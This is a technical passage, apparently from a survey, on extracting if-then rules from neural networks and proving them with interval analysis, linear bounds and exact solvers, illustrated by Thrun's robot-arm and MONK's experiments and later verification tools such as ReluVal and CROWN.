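One m-of-n rule can replace several ordinary rules. The single unit with five on-off inputs described earlier, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, needs three ordinary rules. All three require x1 to be on, together with two of the conditions "x2 on", "x3 on" and "x5 off". So one rule can cover them all: x1 is on, and at least two of those three conditions hold. As a constraint, the second part is:

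x2 + x3 + (1 − x5) ≥ 2

This means x2 + x3 − x5 is at least 1. With x1 = 1, the unit's net input is then at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The opposite class requires a net input of 0 or less, which is a contradiction, so the combined rule is true. A box couldn't express this condition. The smallest box that contains all the relevant inputs fixes only x1, and within it the net input can fall to −7.

Alexander and Mozer give exclusive-or as the simplest behaviour that a single expression of this kind can't capture. "At least one of the two inputs is on" is also true when both are on. But a linear program can take two counting conditions at once, "at least one is on" and "at least one is off". Together they give x1 + x2 = 1, which fixes the net inputs of the hidden units at 2 and −2 and leads to a contradiction with the opposite class. One rule therefore covers both on-off inputs that belong to C.

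### Several classes

With one output unit per class, an exception is an input for which some other class's output is at least as large as C's. The tester runs the analysis once for each other class (nine times if there are ten classes), each time adding the linear condition that this class's net input is at least as large as C's. The rule is true if every run ends in a contradiction.

Each rival must be tested in a separate run. The constraints of a linear program must all hold together, so a single run containing every rival would only test whether they can all match C at the same time. Suppose C's output unit always has a net input of 0.6, while its rivals A and B have net inputs of h and 1 − h, where h is the activation of a hidden unit that varies between 0.1 and 0.9. For both rivals to match C, h would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. The single run would therefore produce a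 contradiction, even though A beats C when h is 0.9.

A rule that excludes a class takes less computation to test. An exception to "I implies not C" is an input for which C's output is larger than every other class's, so a single run includes all the comparisons.

Maire describes rules whose conclusion is also a box, meaning that each of the network's outputs lies within a given range. Such a rule fails if any output falls below its lower limit or rises above its upper limit, so each limit needs its own run unless the transfer function already guarantees it.

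### Rules from a decision tree

The negation test works on rules from any source. Thrun suggested training a decision tree on the same data as the network and testing the tree's rules against the network. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, such as whether x1 is greater than 0.5. When each question compares one input value with a threshold, every path through the tree to a final class defines a box and so supplies a candidate rule.

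Suppose again that the true class is C whenever exactly one of two inputs exceeds 0.5. A tree that splits both inputs at 0.5 divides the square into four smaller squares and classifies all of them correctly. Its rules for C cover the two squares where one input is above 0.5 and the other below. The negation test proves both rules for the exclusive-or network. In each of these squares the inputs sum to between 0.5 and 1.5, but in the second sweep the opposite class would require a sum that is both at most 0.902 and at least 1.098.

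The tree's other two rules are false for the network. One assigns the square where both inputs are below 0.5 to "not C", but the network assigns about 77% of that square to C, including the point (0.25, 0.25), where its output is 0.709. The tree is right about the true class there, but its rule still fails because the test checks only fidelity to the network.

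## How boxes are found and how much they cover

A decision tree supplies candidate boxes, but it fits them to the training data, and the network may classify inputs in them differently than the tree does, as the exclusive-or network did for two of the four boxes above. Thrun describes two searches that use the network itself. One starts from a single example and enlarges a box around it as long as the negation test succeeds. The other starts from the whole input space and cuts it into smaller boxes until the test succeeds for each one.

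A simple class is enough to compare them. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and assigns an input to class C exactly when x1 + x2 ≤ 1, so C is the lower-left half of the square. One output unit without any hidden units can do this. With a single weight layer the negation test certifies every true rule, so if part of C goes uncovered, the cause is the search or the shape of the boxes, not the test. (Inputs exactly on the line take up no area, and the calculations below ignore them.)

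### Growing a box from an example

The search from an example begins with a point that the network assigns to C, say (0.2, 0.2). This point is a box whose intervals have zero width, so it passes the test trivially. The search then moves one side outward by a small amount and repeats the test. If the test succeeds, the search keeps the larger box. If not, it returns to the previous one. In Zilke's description, the search randomly chooses which input's interval to widen and by how much. The search stops when no side can move without losing the guarantee, and the result is called a maximal box. Later methods widen a box around one prediction in much the same way, but test it with stronger solvers.

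A maximal box need not be the largest one. Suppose the search widens x1 as far as possible before changing x2. With x2 still at 0.2, the interval for x1 grows to run from 0 to 0.8. Then x2 can only grow downward, to 0, because raising its upper end would let in inputs near (0.8, 0.2) that sum to more than 1. The final box has an area of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the search instead raises the two upper ends in turn by small equal steps, it reaches the box from 0 to 0.5 in both inputs, whose area of 0.25 is the largest possible for a box inside C. The search can't get from the flat box to the square one, because it would have to lower the upper end of x1, and it only widens intervals.

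Choosing the sides at random mostly avoids this problem. If each step adds 0.01 to one of the two upper ends, chosen by coin toss, the final box has an average area of 0.2485. The starting point also affects the area. From (0.9, 0.1), which lies on the line, neither upper end can move, so the box has an area of only 0.09. If the starting points are spread evenly over C, the average area is 0.208 when the two upper ends rise together and 0.167 when x1's upper end is always raised first.

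Small steps take many tests, but the search can use fewer by halving, because a false rule stays false when its box grows. It tries a side halfway to the edge of the input space, then halfway between the last success and the last failure, and so on. Ten tests locate a side to within a thousandth of the input's range. With five inputs, a box has ten sides, so one rule takes about 100 tests, each with its own linear programs. However, this search pushes one side out as far as it can before starting on the next, which is the order that produced the flat box. A sensible compromise is to move every side the same fraction of the way to the edge, use halving to find the largest fraction that works, and then push out the sides that can still move. Starting from (0.2, 0.2), this gives the largest box.

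### Covering a slanted boundary

Even the largest box covers only half of C. To cover more, the search picks an example outside the existing boxes and grows another box from it.

The best possible result with n boxes is a staircase. Box number i runs from 0 to i/(n + 1) in x1 and from 0 to 1 − i/(n + 1) in x2, so the upper corners of the boxes lie at equal distances along the line. Between the staircase and the line, n + 1 small triangles remain. Each has two sides of length 1/(n + 1) and so an area of 1/(2(n + 1)²). Together they leave:

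uncovered area = 1 / (2(n + 1))

Unequal steps would leave more of C uncovered. Since C has an area of 1/2, nine boxes miss a tenth of it, 99 miss a hundredth, and 999 miss a thousandth, and no finite number covers all of it.

Torrisi, Bemporad and Filippi (2003), in *Inner and Outer Approximations of Polytopes Using Boxes*, treat the same trade-off for polytopes, shapes with flat sides such as this triangle. They want a small volume error and few boxes, but the two aims conflict. One of their procedures places one box inside the shape and then fills the remaining pieces in the same way. In the triangle, the largest box leaves two triangles half as wide, the largest boxes in those leave four triangles a quarter as wide as the original, and so on.

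Boxes grown from examples don't stay within the remaining pieces. Suppose the first box runs from 0 to 0.5 in both inputs and the next example is (0.7, 0.2). If the upper ends rise together, the new box runs from 0 to 0.75 in x1 and from 0 to 0.25 in x2. Its area is 0.1875, but the first box already covers two thirds of that. The overlap doesn't affect correctness, since both rules are true and boxes for different classes can never overlap. But the total area of the boxes overstates how much they cover together. The nine boxes of the best staircase have a total area of 1.65 and cover 0.45, so a covered point lies in about 3.7 boxes on average.

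### Splitting the input space

Thrun's other search keeps a list of unproved rules, starting with the most general ones, "everything is in C" and "nothing is in C". When the test proves a rule, the search removes that rule and its opposite from the list. When the test fails, the search replaces the rule with several narrower ones that together cover the same inputs, for example by cutting the box into parts.

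For the class C defined by x1 + x2 ≤ 1, neither of the two starting rules is true. The search halves both sides of the square, giving four smaller squares. The lower-left square is entirely inside C and the upper-right square is entirely outside it. The line x1 + x2 = 1 crosses the other two, so the search cuts each of them into four. Each round doubles the number of undecided squares and divides the area of each by four, so after k rounds 2^k squares are undecided and their total area is 2^−k.

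By then, the search has certified 2^k − 1 squares inside C. They fill exactly the same region as the best staircase of 2^k − 1 boxes. After three halvings, seven squares or seven staircase boxes cover all but an eighth of C. Splitting therefore loses no coverage here by using boxes that don't overlap.

The original line leaves 12.5% of the area undecided after three halvings, partly because it happens to pass through the corners of the squares. If the class were x1 + x2 ≤ 0.9, 15 of the 64 squares, or 23.4% of the area, would be undecided.

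Thrun writes that the procedure continues until the list is empty and rules describe the whole input domain. With a slanted boundary, that never happens, so a program needs a minimum box size at which it stops cutting. With on-off inputs, the search always ends, at worst with rules that each describe a single input. Cutting a box in this case means adding a condition to a rule, and the search tries every rule with one condition before any with two. For the exclusive-or network, it would stop at two conditions.

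Splitting also makes it easy to measure how much remains undecided, because the boxes don't overlap and their volumes add up. The boxes certified for C lie inside the class, and adding the undecided boxes gives a region that must contain the whole class. Grown boxes can overlap, so their combined coverage has to be estimated by drawing random points and counting how many fall in at least one box. This is accurate enough for most purposes (10,000 points give the answer to within about one percentage point), but it can't prove that the boxes cover everything.

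### More inputs

Boxes fit slanted boundaries much worse when there are more inputs. Suppose a network has d inputs between 0 and 1 and assigns them to class C if their average is at most 0.5. With two inputs, C is the region x1 + x2 ≤ 1. C fills half of the input space for any d. The largest box inside C runs from 0 to 0.5 in every input, so its volume is 2^−d. It covers 25% of the space with two inputs, 12.5% with three and about 3% with five.

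The table shows how much of the space stays undecided when the search splits every side of every undecided box in half. The number of undecided boxes is in brackets.

| Halvings | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (2) | 75% (6) | 93.8% (30) |
| 2 | 25% (4) | 37.5% (24) | 56.6% (580) |
| 3 | 12.5% (8) | 18.8% (96) | 29.5% (9,680) |
| 4 | 6.3% (16) | 9.4% (384) | 14.9% (156,480) |

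Each further halving cuts the undecided volume roughly in half, whatever the number of inputs. But with d inputs, it also multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d−1), which is 2 for two inputs and 16 for five. After four halvings with five inputs, the search has certified 162,542 boxes, and about 15% of the space is still undecided.

How much a box can cover depends on how many inputs affect the boundary. If a network has five inputs but its class depends only on whether x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the largest box still covers 25% of the space, because the intervals for the other three inputs can run from 0 to 1. Growing a box widens those intervals to the full range automatically. Splitting cuts them needlessly unless the search chooses which sides to cut. If every side is halved three times, adding one irrelevant input to x1 and x2 raises the number of undecided boxes from 8 to 64.

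El Mekkaoui and colleagues observe that methods that generate and test candidate rules can have difficulty with large networks, and that some researchers therefore simplify the network before extracting rules. Simplification can reduce the computation needed for each test, but it reduces the number of boxes only if it also changes the boundary, for example by removing an input.

### Thrun's robot arm

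Thrun's main experiment used the growing search. He trained a network on 8,192 examples to model a Mitsubishi RV-M1, a robot arm with five joints. The network computes the position of the arm's tip and the angle of its hand to the table it stands on from the joint angles. Thrun called a combination of joint angles unsafe if it would put the tip below the table's surface, since trying to reach it could damage the robot. He called all other combinations safe, so the class depends on one output, the height of the tip.

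He drew joint angles at random, and whenever a combination fell outside all existing boxes, he grew a new box from it. The results are averages and count the rules for both classes. The last column, which isn't in his paper, is the total of the individual coverages divided by the combined coverage. This gives the average number of boxes containing a covered point.

| Rules | Average coverage per rule | Combined coverage | Boxes per covered point |
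|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% | 3.2 |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% | 5.4 |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% | 19 |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% | 40 |

The rules overlap heavily, even though Thrun started each one from a point that no earlier rule covered. The last 9,000 rules each cover about 0.24% of the space on average but add only about 0.0025% to the combined coverage. Earlier boxes already cover nearly all of each new box, as in the example with two inputs.

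Thrun writes that as few as 11 rules, on average, cover more than half of the input space, but in his table ten rules cover 30.2% and even 100 cover only 47.8%. The table is probably more reliable, since the text repeats the table's final figure of 84.4% and describes the same slow progress towards the class boundary. The paper also says that the network had four input units, but the extracted rules start with ten limits, two per joint, which suggests that it had five.

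The most striking single rule grew from the joint angles (30°, 80°, 20°, 60°, −20°). Eight of its ten limits disappeared as the box reached the edges of the input space, which left:

if a2 ≤ 90.5° and a3 ≤ 27.3°, then SAFE

Here a2 and a3 are the angles of the second and third joints. This is the rule that covers 17.1% of the space of joint angles. If the class boundary depended equally on all five inputs, as in the previous table, no box could cover more than about 3%. This rule can be larger because the boundary near its starting point depends mainly on a few joints. Thrun reports that such general rules were frequent for starting points well inside a class, while points near the boundary, where the tip is close to the tabletop, produced narrow ones.

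He is right that a finite number of rules will never cover the space, but he attributes this to the highly nonlinear boundary between the two classes. The actual reason is that boxes can only match a boundary made up of pieces that run parallel to the axes. Even with a straight boundary such as x1 + x2 = 1, no finite set of boxes covers the area beneath it.

With five inputs, the geometry suggests that halving the uncovered share takes about 16 times as many boxes. Progress in Thrun's experiment was slightly slower than this. The number of rules grew a thousandfold while the uncovered share fell from 69.8% to 15.6%, slightly more than two halvings. If each further halving took 16 times as many rules, covering 99% of the space would take around 600 million rules. This is only an extrapolation from an artificial class, but it suggests that running the program for longer would not have covered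 the remaining space.

### The MONK's problems

Thrun also applied the method to a standard set of test problems with discrete inputs. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) describes these problems, which were used to compare learning algorithms at a 1991 summer school. The inputs are 432 imaginary robots, which differ in six attributes: head shape, body shape, whether the robot is smiling, what it is holding, jacket colour and whether it wears a tie. In each problem, a learning algorithm is trained on some of the robots and their classes, and must predict the classes of the rest.

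The robots that belong to the class are those for which:

- in problem 1, the head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red;
- in problem 2, exactly two of the six attributes have their first value (such as a round head or a red jacket);
- in problem 3, the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket isn't blue and the body isn't an octagon.

In problem 3, about 5% of the training examples are labeled with the wrong class. A network trained by backpropagation classified all 432 robots correctly in problems 1 and 2. In problem 3 it classified 93.1% correctly, or 97.2% when trained with a method that keeps the weights small.

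Thrun's 1995 paper reports the outcome of rule extraction in one sentence, which states that validity interval analysis "successfully extracted compact target concepts" using the published weights of these networks. The paper doesn't give the rules or their number, and refers to the 1993 technical report for details. On the first two problems, the network makes no mistakes, so rules that match it on every robot also match the true classes. On the third, rules that match the network exactly must reproduce its errors on 12 or 30 robots, depending on the training method.

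The number of rules needed depends on what conditions a rule can contain. Problem 1 needs four ordinary rules, one for red jackets and one for each of the three shapes that head and body can share. Problem 2 needs 142 rules, one for each robot in the class, if a condition can only require an attribute to have a particular value. Every rule must then specify every attribute, because changing any of them could change the count. If conditions can also exclude a value, as in "the jacket isn't red", 15 rules are enough, one for each pair of attributes. A single rule is enough if it can count how many conditions hold, and validity interval analysis can test such a rule.

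There are only 432 possible inputs, so running the network on all of them takes almost no time and shows what it does without a proof. The search is worthwhile here only because it groups the inputs into short rules. For the robot arm, however, trying every input is impossible.

### Growing a box by gradient descent

*A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, 2003) replaced the trial and error of the growing search with calculus. Its method passes a box forward through the network, as Gallant did, to get an interval for each output unit. The ends of those intervals depend smoothly on the ends of the input intervals, so a program can compute how each output limit changes when a side of the box moves.

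The method needs a target for the outputs. Each class has its own output unit, and a box for class 2 should keep that unit's activation between 0.5 and 1 and all the others between 0 and 0.5. If output k has the interval from L_k to U_k and its target interval runs from l_k to u_k, the error to be reduced is:

E = ¼ Σ_k [(u_k − U_k)² + (l_k − L_k)²]

The program uses gradient descent, moving the sides of the box step by step in the directions that reduce the error E fastest. Networks are trained the same way, but here the weights stay fixed and the inputs change. A single point is a good starting box because its output intervals have no width while the targets are 0.5 wide, so reducing E makes the box expand. In trials with two inputs, the box usually stopped expanding when it touched the borders of the class.

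A small error does not prove the rule, because the formula penalises an output interval that extends beyond its target no more than one that falls equally short of it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that the final box will "normally" correspond to a valid rule, so a program still has to check that the output intervals lie inside their targets. When they do, the rule is certain, for the same reason that Gallant's rules are.

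Steepest descent doesn't always give the largest box, because it extends the box fastest along the input with the largest weight, which has the least room to grow. For the class x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the weights are equal, so both upper ends rise at the same rate and a box started at (0.2, 0.2) reaches the best area of 0.25. For the class x1 + 3x2 ≤ 1, with a start at (0.1, 0.1), the upper end for x2 rises three times as fast as the one for x1, and the box stops at the corner (0.16, 0.28) with an area of 0.045. Extending x1 first gives an area of 0.07, and the largest possible box has an area of 0.083.

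To cover the whole space, the program goes through a grid of equally spaced points and grows a new box from each point that no existing box covers. The number of grid points rises exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with six values per input has 1,296 points for four inputs and 46,656 for six. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for networks with few inputs, and they chose four datasets with at most six inputs. These were BALANCE (a balance scale), BUPA (liver disorders), and MONK1 and MONK2 (the first two MONK's problems). For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random starting weights and different divisions of the data.

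Coverage was measured on two sets of 10,000 random points. One set contains only points where exactly one output unit is active, meaning that it exceeds 0.5, and the other is unrestricted. The figures in the table are averages over the ten networks, except in the last column, which gives the coverage of points with one active output for the network with the fewest rules.

| Dataset | Grid spacing | Rules | Points with one active output covered | All points covered | Fewest rules (coverage) |
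|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALANCE | 0.2 | 331 | 74.2% | 65.6% | 323 (75.0%) |
| BALANCE | 0.13 | 746 | 83.1% | 73.8% | 671 (82.0%) |
| BUPA | 0.2 | 6,357 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 64 (100%) |
| BUPA | 0.13 | 19,290 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 1 (89.3%) |
| MONK1 | 0.2 | 8,900 | 81.1% | 81.1% | 5,036 (82.4%) |
| MONK1 | 0.13 | 47,211 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 35,842 (82.6%) |
| MONK2 | 0.2 | 7,288 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 64 (100%) |
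| MONK2 | 0.13 | 12,943 | 83.2% | 82.7% | 1 (87.6%) |

No rule of this kind can cover points where two outputs are active, or none. On BALANCE, these points make up 11.6% of the space, since dividing 65.57% by 74.15% shows that exactly one output is active in the other 88.4%. The paper gives 8.58% because it subtracts the two percentages, even though they have different bases.

Growing more boxes from 5,000 random points outside the existing boxes raised coverage on BALANCE to 95.2% of the points with one active output and 85.5% of all points. It also raised the average number of rules to 2,963, so the last part of the space again took many rules to cover.

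The paper presents its smallest rule sets as very interesting results, but they may reflect the networks more than the method. If a single box covers almost 90% of the space, the network assigns that much of the space to one class. On MONK2, a network that always gave the more common answer would be right for 67% of the robots, and one rule would describe it completely. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't report how accurate their networks were, so it is hard to tell whether the networks with short rule sets had learned much.

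The finer grid also produced more rules but, oddly, lower coverage on BUPA and MONK2. The edges of the space may be responsible. Steps of 0.2 from 0 reach 1 exactly, but steps of 0.13 stop at 0.91, so no box starts in the outermost strip. With six inputs, a box that spans 98% of each input's range contains only 89% of the space, close to what the single rules cover.

### Why the coverage figures can't be compared

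These results don't establish that gradient descent is the better search, even though 331 rules cover 74% on BALANCE and 1,000 rules cover 62% for the robot arm. The networks learned different tasks with different numbers of inputs, and, as the examples above show, the shape of the boundary can change the number of boxes by orders of magnitude. The 74% also excludes inputs at which the network's answer is unclear, while Thrun's 62% is a share of all inputs, because a single threshold on the height of the tip classifies every joint position. The 66% for all points on BALANCE is therefore closer to Thrun's measure.

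The two experiments also used different stopping criteria and tests. Thrun measured coverage after fixed numbers of rules, while Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues continued until every grid point had either a rule or no clear class. They tested boxes by forward propagation alone, which accepts fewer true rules than Thrun's test does. A fair comparison would run both searches on the same networks with the same test, which neither paper does.

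Both papers measure coverage by volume, which treats every combination of inputs as equally likely. That is reasonable for joint angles. It means very little for the MONK's problems, because almost all random points lie between the values that stand for real attributes. For example, a robot is either smiling or not, so a point between those two values describes no real robot. Volume can also mislead when inputs are continuous. The nine-box staircase covers every point for which x1 + x2 is at most 0.9 but only about 47% of the strip between 0.9 and 1. The nine rules therefore cover every input that occurs in practice if all of those inputs fall below 0.9, but miss more than half of them if they crowd near the boundary.

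More recent software measures coverage on data instead. *Prophecy* (2025) uses decision trees to extract rules from a network, then tries to prove them. It can also calculate how much in-distribution data (the kind of data the network is meant to handle) falls inside the proved regions.

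## Why true rules go unproved and how later methods prove more

Thrun's searches can certify only boxes that pass the negation test. When the test fails on a true rule, the growing search stops too early and the splitting search cuts a box it could have kept whole. Such failures occurred with the four-hidden-unit network. They happen because the algorithm passes only a separate interval for each unit from one weight layer to the next, with no information about how the units depend on each other.

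### What gets lost between layers

A made-up network with three hidden units shows the loss in detail. Its two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the input belongs to class C if the output exceeds 0.5:

h1 = σ(x1)

h2 = σ(x2)

h3 = σ((x1 + x2)/2)

output = σ(0.1 − h1 − h2 + 2h3)

Since h3 depends on the average of the two inputs, 2h3 stays close to h1 + h2. The output unit's net input is lowest at (−1, 1/3), where it is 0.083, so it is always above 0 and the class is always C.

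Forward propagation gives each hidden unit the interval [0.269, 0.731], so its lower bound on the output unit's net input is 0.1 − 0.731 − 0.731 + 2 × 0.269 = −0.824. To test the rule "every input belongs to C", the refinement adds the condition for the opposite class:

0.1 − h1 − h2 + 2h3 ≤ 0

Because h1 and h2 are each at most 0.731, h3 can be at most (0.731 + 0.731 − 0.1)/2 = 0.681. In the first weight layer, this limits x1 + x2 to 1.517. Either input can still be 1 as long as the other is at most 0.517, so the intervals of h1 and h2 don't change. No other bound changes, and the refinement stops without a contradiction.

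The new limit rules out x1 and x2 both being 1, and so h1 and h2 both being 0.731. But two separate intervals can't exclude only that combination. When the algorithm returns to the second weight layer, it again allows h1 = h2 = 0.731, even together with h3 = 0.269. This is impossible, because two inputs of 1 would need to have an average of −1.

### Splitting the box

One remedy is to cut the box into smaller ones and test each separately. In a small box every unit has a narrow interval, so impossible combinations are always close to possible ones. The table shows the results for the network with three hidden units.

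| Side of each square | Squares | Worst lower bound from forward propagation | Squares proved by Thrun's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.824 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.376 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16 | −0.147 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 64 | −0.029 | 64 |
| 0.125 | 256 | 0.028 | 256 |

With squares of side 0.25, Thrun's test proves the rule everywhere. In the square where both inputs run from 0 to 0.25, for example, the opposite class requires h1 and h2 to be at least 0.538, so each input must be at least 0.152. It also requires h3 to be at most 0.512, so the inputs must sum to at most 0.098, which contradicts the first requirement. Forward propagation alone needs one more halving.

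The earlier splitting search could never finish because a slanted class boundary crossed the box. Here the whole box belongs to C, so splitting only has to tighten the bounds enough to prove the rule. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, prove that repeated halving reduces the error in the bounds below any chosen level after finitely many steps. Their proof requires a limit on how fast the network's output can change, which every network with finitely many layers of the usual kind satisfies. Splitting therefore eventually proves any rule that holds with some margin.

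But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as in the earlier splitting search. Cutting each input's range into eight pieces gives 64 boxes for two inputs, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten.

ReluVal, a program by Wang and colleagues, reduces this computation by using derivatives to estimate which input affects the output most, then halving that input's interval. If it can prove that the output only rises or only falls as an input increases, it checks the two ends of that input's interval instead of cutting it.

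### Symbolic intervals

Later methods also reduce the need for splitting by carrying more than intervals from layer to layer. For each unit, ReluVal keeps the lower and upper bounds as formulas in terms of the network's inputs where it can, and replaces the formulas with numbers as late as possible.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a small ReLU network that steers a drone. The inputs are the distance x to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and that aircraft's angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden unit computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output, the steering angle, is the first minus the second. The goal is to prove that the steering angle never exceeds 20.

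With ordinary intervals, the hidden units lie between 11 and 27 and between 5 and 11, so the output lies between 0 and 22. But no input gives 22, since the first unit can't be at its maximum while the second is at its minimum. With formulas, the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, and this proves the property. Halving the interval for the angle also works, though less well, giving bounds of 2 and 20.

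The formulas are exact here because both hidden units have positive net inputs throughout the box, so each ReLU passes its net input on unchanged. If a unit's net input could be either positive or negative, no single linear formula would describe its activation. ReluVal then uses plain numbers for that unit, which discards its relation to the other units, and compensates by splitting.

Wang and colleagues found that symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67% on average compared with ordinary intervals. They tested ReluVal on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that output turning advice to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, and on a network that classifies handwritten digits. ReluVal ran 200 times faster on average than Reluplex, an exact solver from the year before. It also proved within four hours a property that Reluplex had left undecided after more than five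 days. These speed gains come from using symbolic intervals and splitting together, and from running the work on several processor cores, so they don't measure the benefit of symbolic intervals alone.

### Linear bounds

ReluVal can't carry its formulas through a logistic unit, because the unit's activation is never a linear function of its net input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) solve this in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* with a method called CROWN. It encloses each unit's transfer function between two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it over the range of possible net inputs.

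For example, the upper line for a ReLU unit with net inputs from −1 to 3 can run from an output of 0 at a net input of −1 to an output of 3 at a net input of 3. For a logistic unit whose range includes both negative and positive net inputs, the upper line starts on the curve at the left end of the range and touches it again further right. If it would touch the curve beyond the right end of the range, the line instead joins the points on the curve at the two ends.

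CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it replaces each hidden activation with its lower line if the activation's weight is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. In a deeper network, it repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true output, and its lowest value over a box is easy to compute.

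The network with three hidden units takes only a few lines. All three net inputs run from −1 to 1. The upper line leaves the logistic curve at −1 and touches it again at about 0.488, and by symmetry the lower line is its mirror image:

upper line: 0.50462 + 0.23568 × net

lower line: 0.49538 + 0.23568 × net

In the output unit's net input, h1 and h2 have negative weights and h3 has a positive one, so:

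output net input ≥ 0.1 − (0.50462 + 0.23568x1) − (0.50462 + 0.23568x2) + 2(0.49538 + 0.23568(x1 + x2)/2)

The terms with x1 and x2 cancel, leaving a lower bound of 0.0815, just below the true minimum of 0.0833. The bound is above 0, so CROWN proves the rule in one pass without splitting. The terms cancel completely because all three units have the same range and therefore lines with the same slope. In most networks some multiple of each input remains, but much of the false variation still cancels.

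But CROWN isn't simply a stronger version of Thrun's test. The table compares the two on this network and on two from earlier sections, one with a single pair of hidden units that always add up to 1 and the other with two such pairs. The numbers are lower bounds on the output unit's net input, and a bound above 0 proves the rule.

| Network | True minimum | Forward propagation | Thrun's test | Linear bounds |
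|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden units | 0.083 | −0.824 | Not proved | 0.082 (proved) |
| Two mirrored pairs | 0.5 | −1.023 | Not proved | 0.391 (proved) |
| One mirrored pair | 0.1 | −0.864 | Proved | −0.099 (not proved) |

Linear bounds fail in the last row because the hidden units' net inputs run from −4 to 4, and the logistic curve bends a lot over that range. No straight line that stays below the curve throughout can be higher than 0.401 at a net input of 0, where the curve is at 0.5. Two such lines add up to at most 0.801, which is less than the 0.9 needed. Thrun's linear programs convert each bound through the curve exactly but pass no relations between units to the next layer, while linear bounds keep those relations but only approximate the curve.

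In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues let the upper and lower lines have different slopes and chose them separately for each unit. This improved the certified bounds by up to 26% over an earlier method that used equal slopes for ReLU networks. CROWN took only about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units.

### Exact solvers and branching

For ReLU networks, a solver can avoid approximation. A ReLU unit is active if its net input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear. A single linear program covering all the layers can then determine whether any input with that pattern of states breaks the rule.

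The difficulty is the number of patterns, which doubles with each unit whose state isn't known. With 300 such units, there are about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Exact solvers therefore choose one undecided unit, consider its two states separately, and look for a contradiction in each before deciding any more units. A single contradiction can eliminate an enormous number of patterns.

One way to organise this search is mixed-integer programming, which extends linear programming with variables that can only be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's net input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and let z be 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Four linear constraints then describe the unit's activation h exactly:

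h ≥ 0, h ≥ net, h ≤ uz, h ≤ net − l(1 − z)

If z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal the net input. If z = 0, the first and third force h to be 0. A solver first lets z take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program with a larger set of solutions. If that program has no solution, the rule is true. Otherwise the solver sets one z to 0 and then to 1 and continues. Narrower limits l and u speed up the search because they leave fewer false solutions.

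Reluplex searches the same cases with a different solver, which combines logical reasoning with linear constraints. Zhang and colleagues note that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest change that alters the class of a single input on an ACAS Xu-sized network, with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units. Finding exact answers was practical only for very small networks.

Branching also strengthens linear bounds on logistic units, although it never makes the units exactly linear. In the network with one mirrored pair, cutting the range of h1's net input at 0 raises the lower bound from −0.099 to −0.041. Cutting it at −2, 0 and 2 raises the bound to 0.059, which proves the rule. The error falls with the square of the width of the pieces, so small margins don't need too many pieces. With a margin of 0.001 instead of 0.1, 28 equal pieces are enough, whereas Thrun's test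 takes 483 sweeps to reach the contradiction.

### What no method of this kind can avoid

Another approach is to choose a network for which plain intervals are enough, as engineers do when they train one to give tight bounds as well as correct answers. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* proves that this approach has limits even for very simple tasks.

Its main theorem concerns ReLU networks that have to separate three points on a line. The class should stay the same over an interval around each point, and neighbouring intervals meet at their ends, as [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3] do. No network, whatever its shape, lets forward propagation prove the right class for all the smaller intervals inside these three. Some networks do give the right class, including some with only one hidden layer, so the failure comes from the proof method.

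A stricter theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, even when gaps separate the intervals. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. For any α between 0 and 1, if there are at least 2/α (rounded up) plus 5 points, forward propagation can't prove for all of them that the class stays the same within a distance α. For α = 0.5, forward propagation fails with nine points, even though the gaps between neighbouring intervals are as wide as the intervals.

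These theorems don't apply to a program that splits the intervals or to Thrun's test, which also uses the condition on the output. They may explain why training for tight intervals lowers accuracy. When the paper appeared in 2021, the best networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, were more than 95% accurate, but the best proved result covered only about 60% of the photographs.

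The gap has narrowed only a little. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes six image classifiers trained with recent methods to be easy to verify. One of them classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a current solver proves that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. Another 6.6% remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so slow proofs explain less than half of the gap.

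Exact methods are limited instead by computing time. Wurm showed that checking rules for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete for rules about boxes, rules with slanted linear conditions, m-of-n rules and monotonicity rules. Under a monotonicity rule, changing certain inputs in a certain direction never removes the class. Wurm assumes that the weights are rational, that the network computes exactly, and that the computer is a Turing machine, the standard model in complexity theory.

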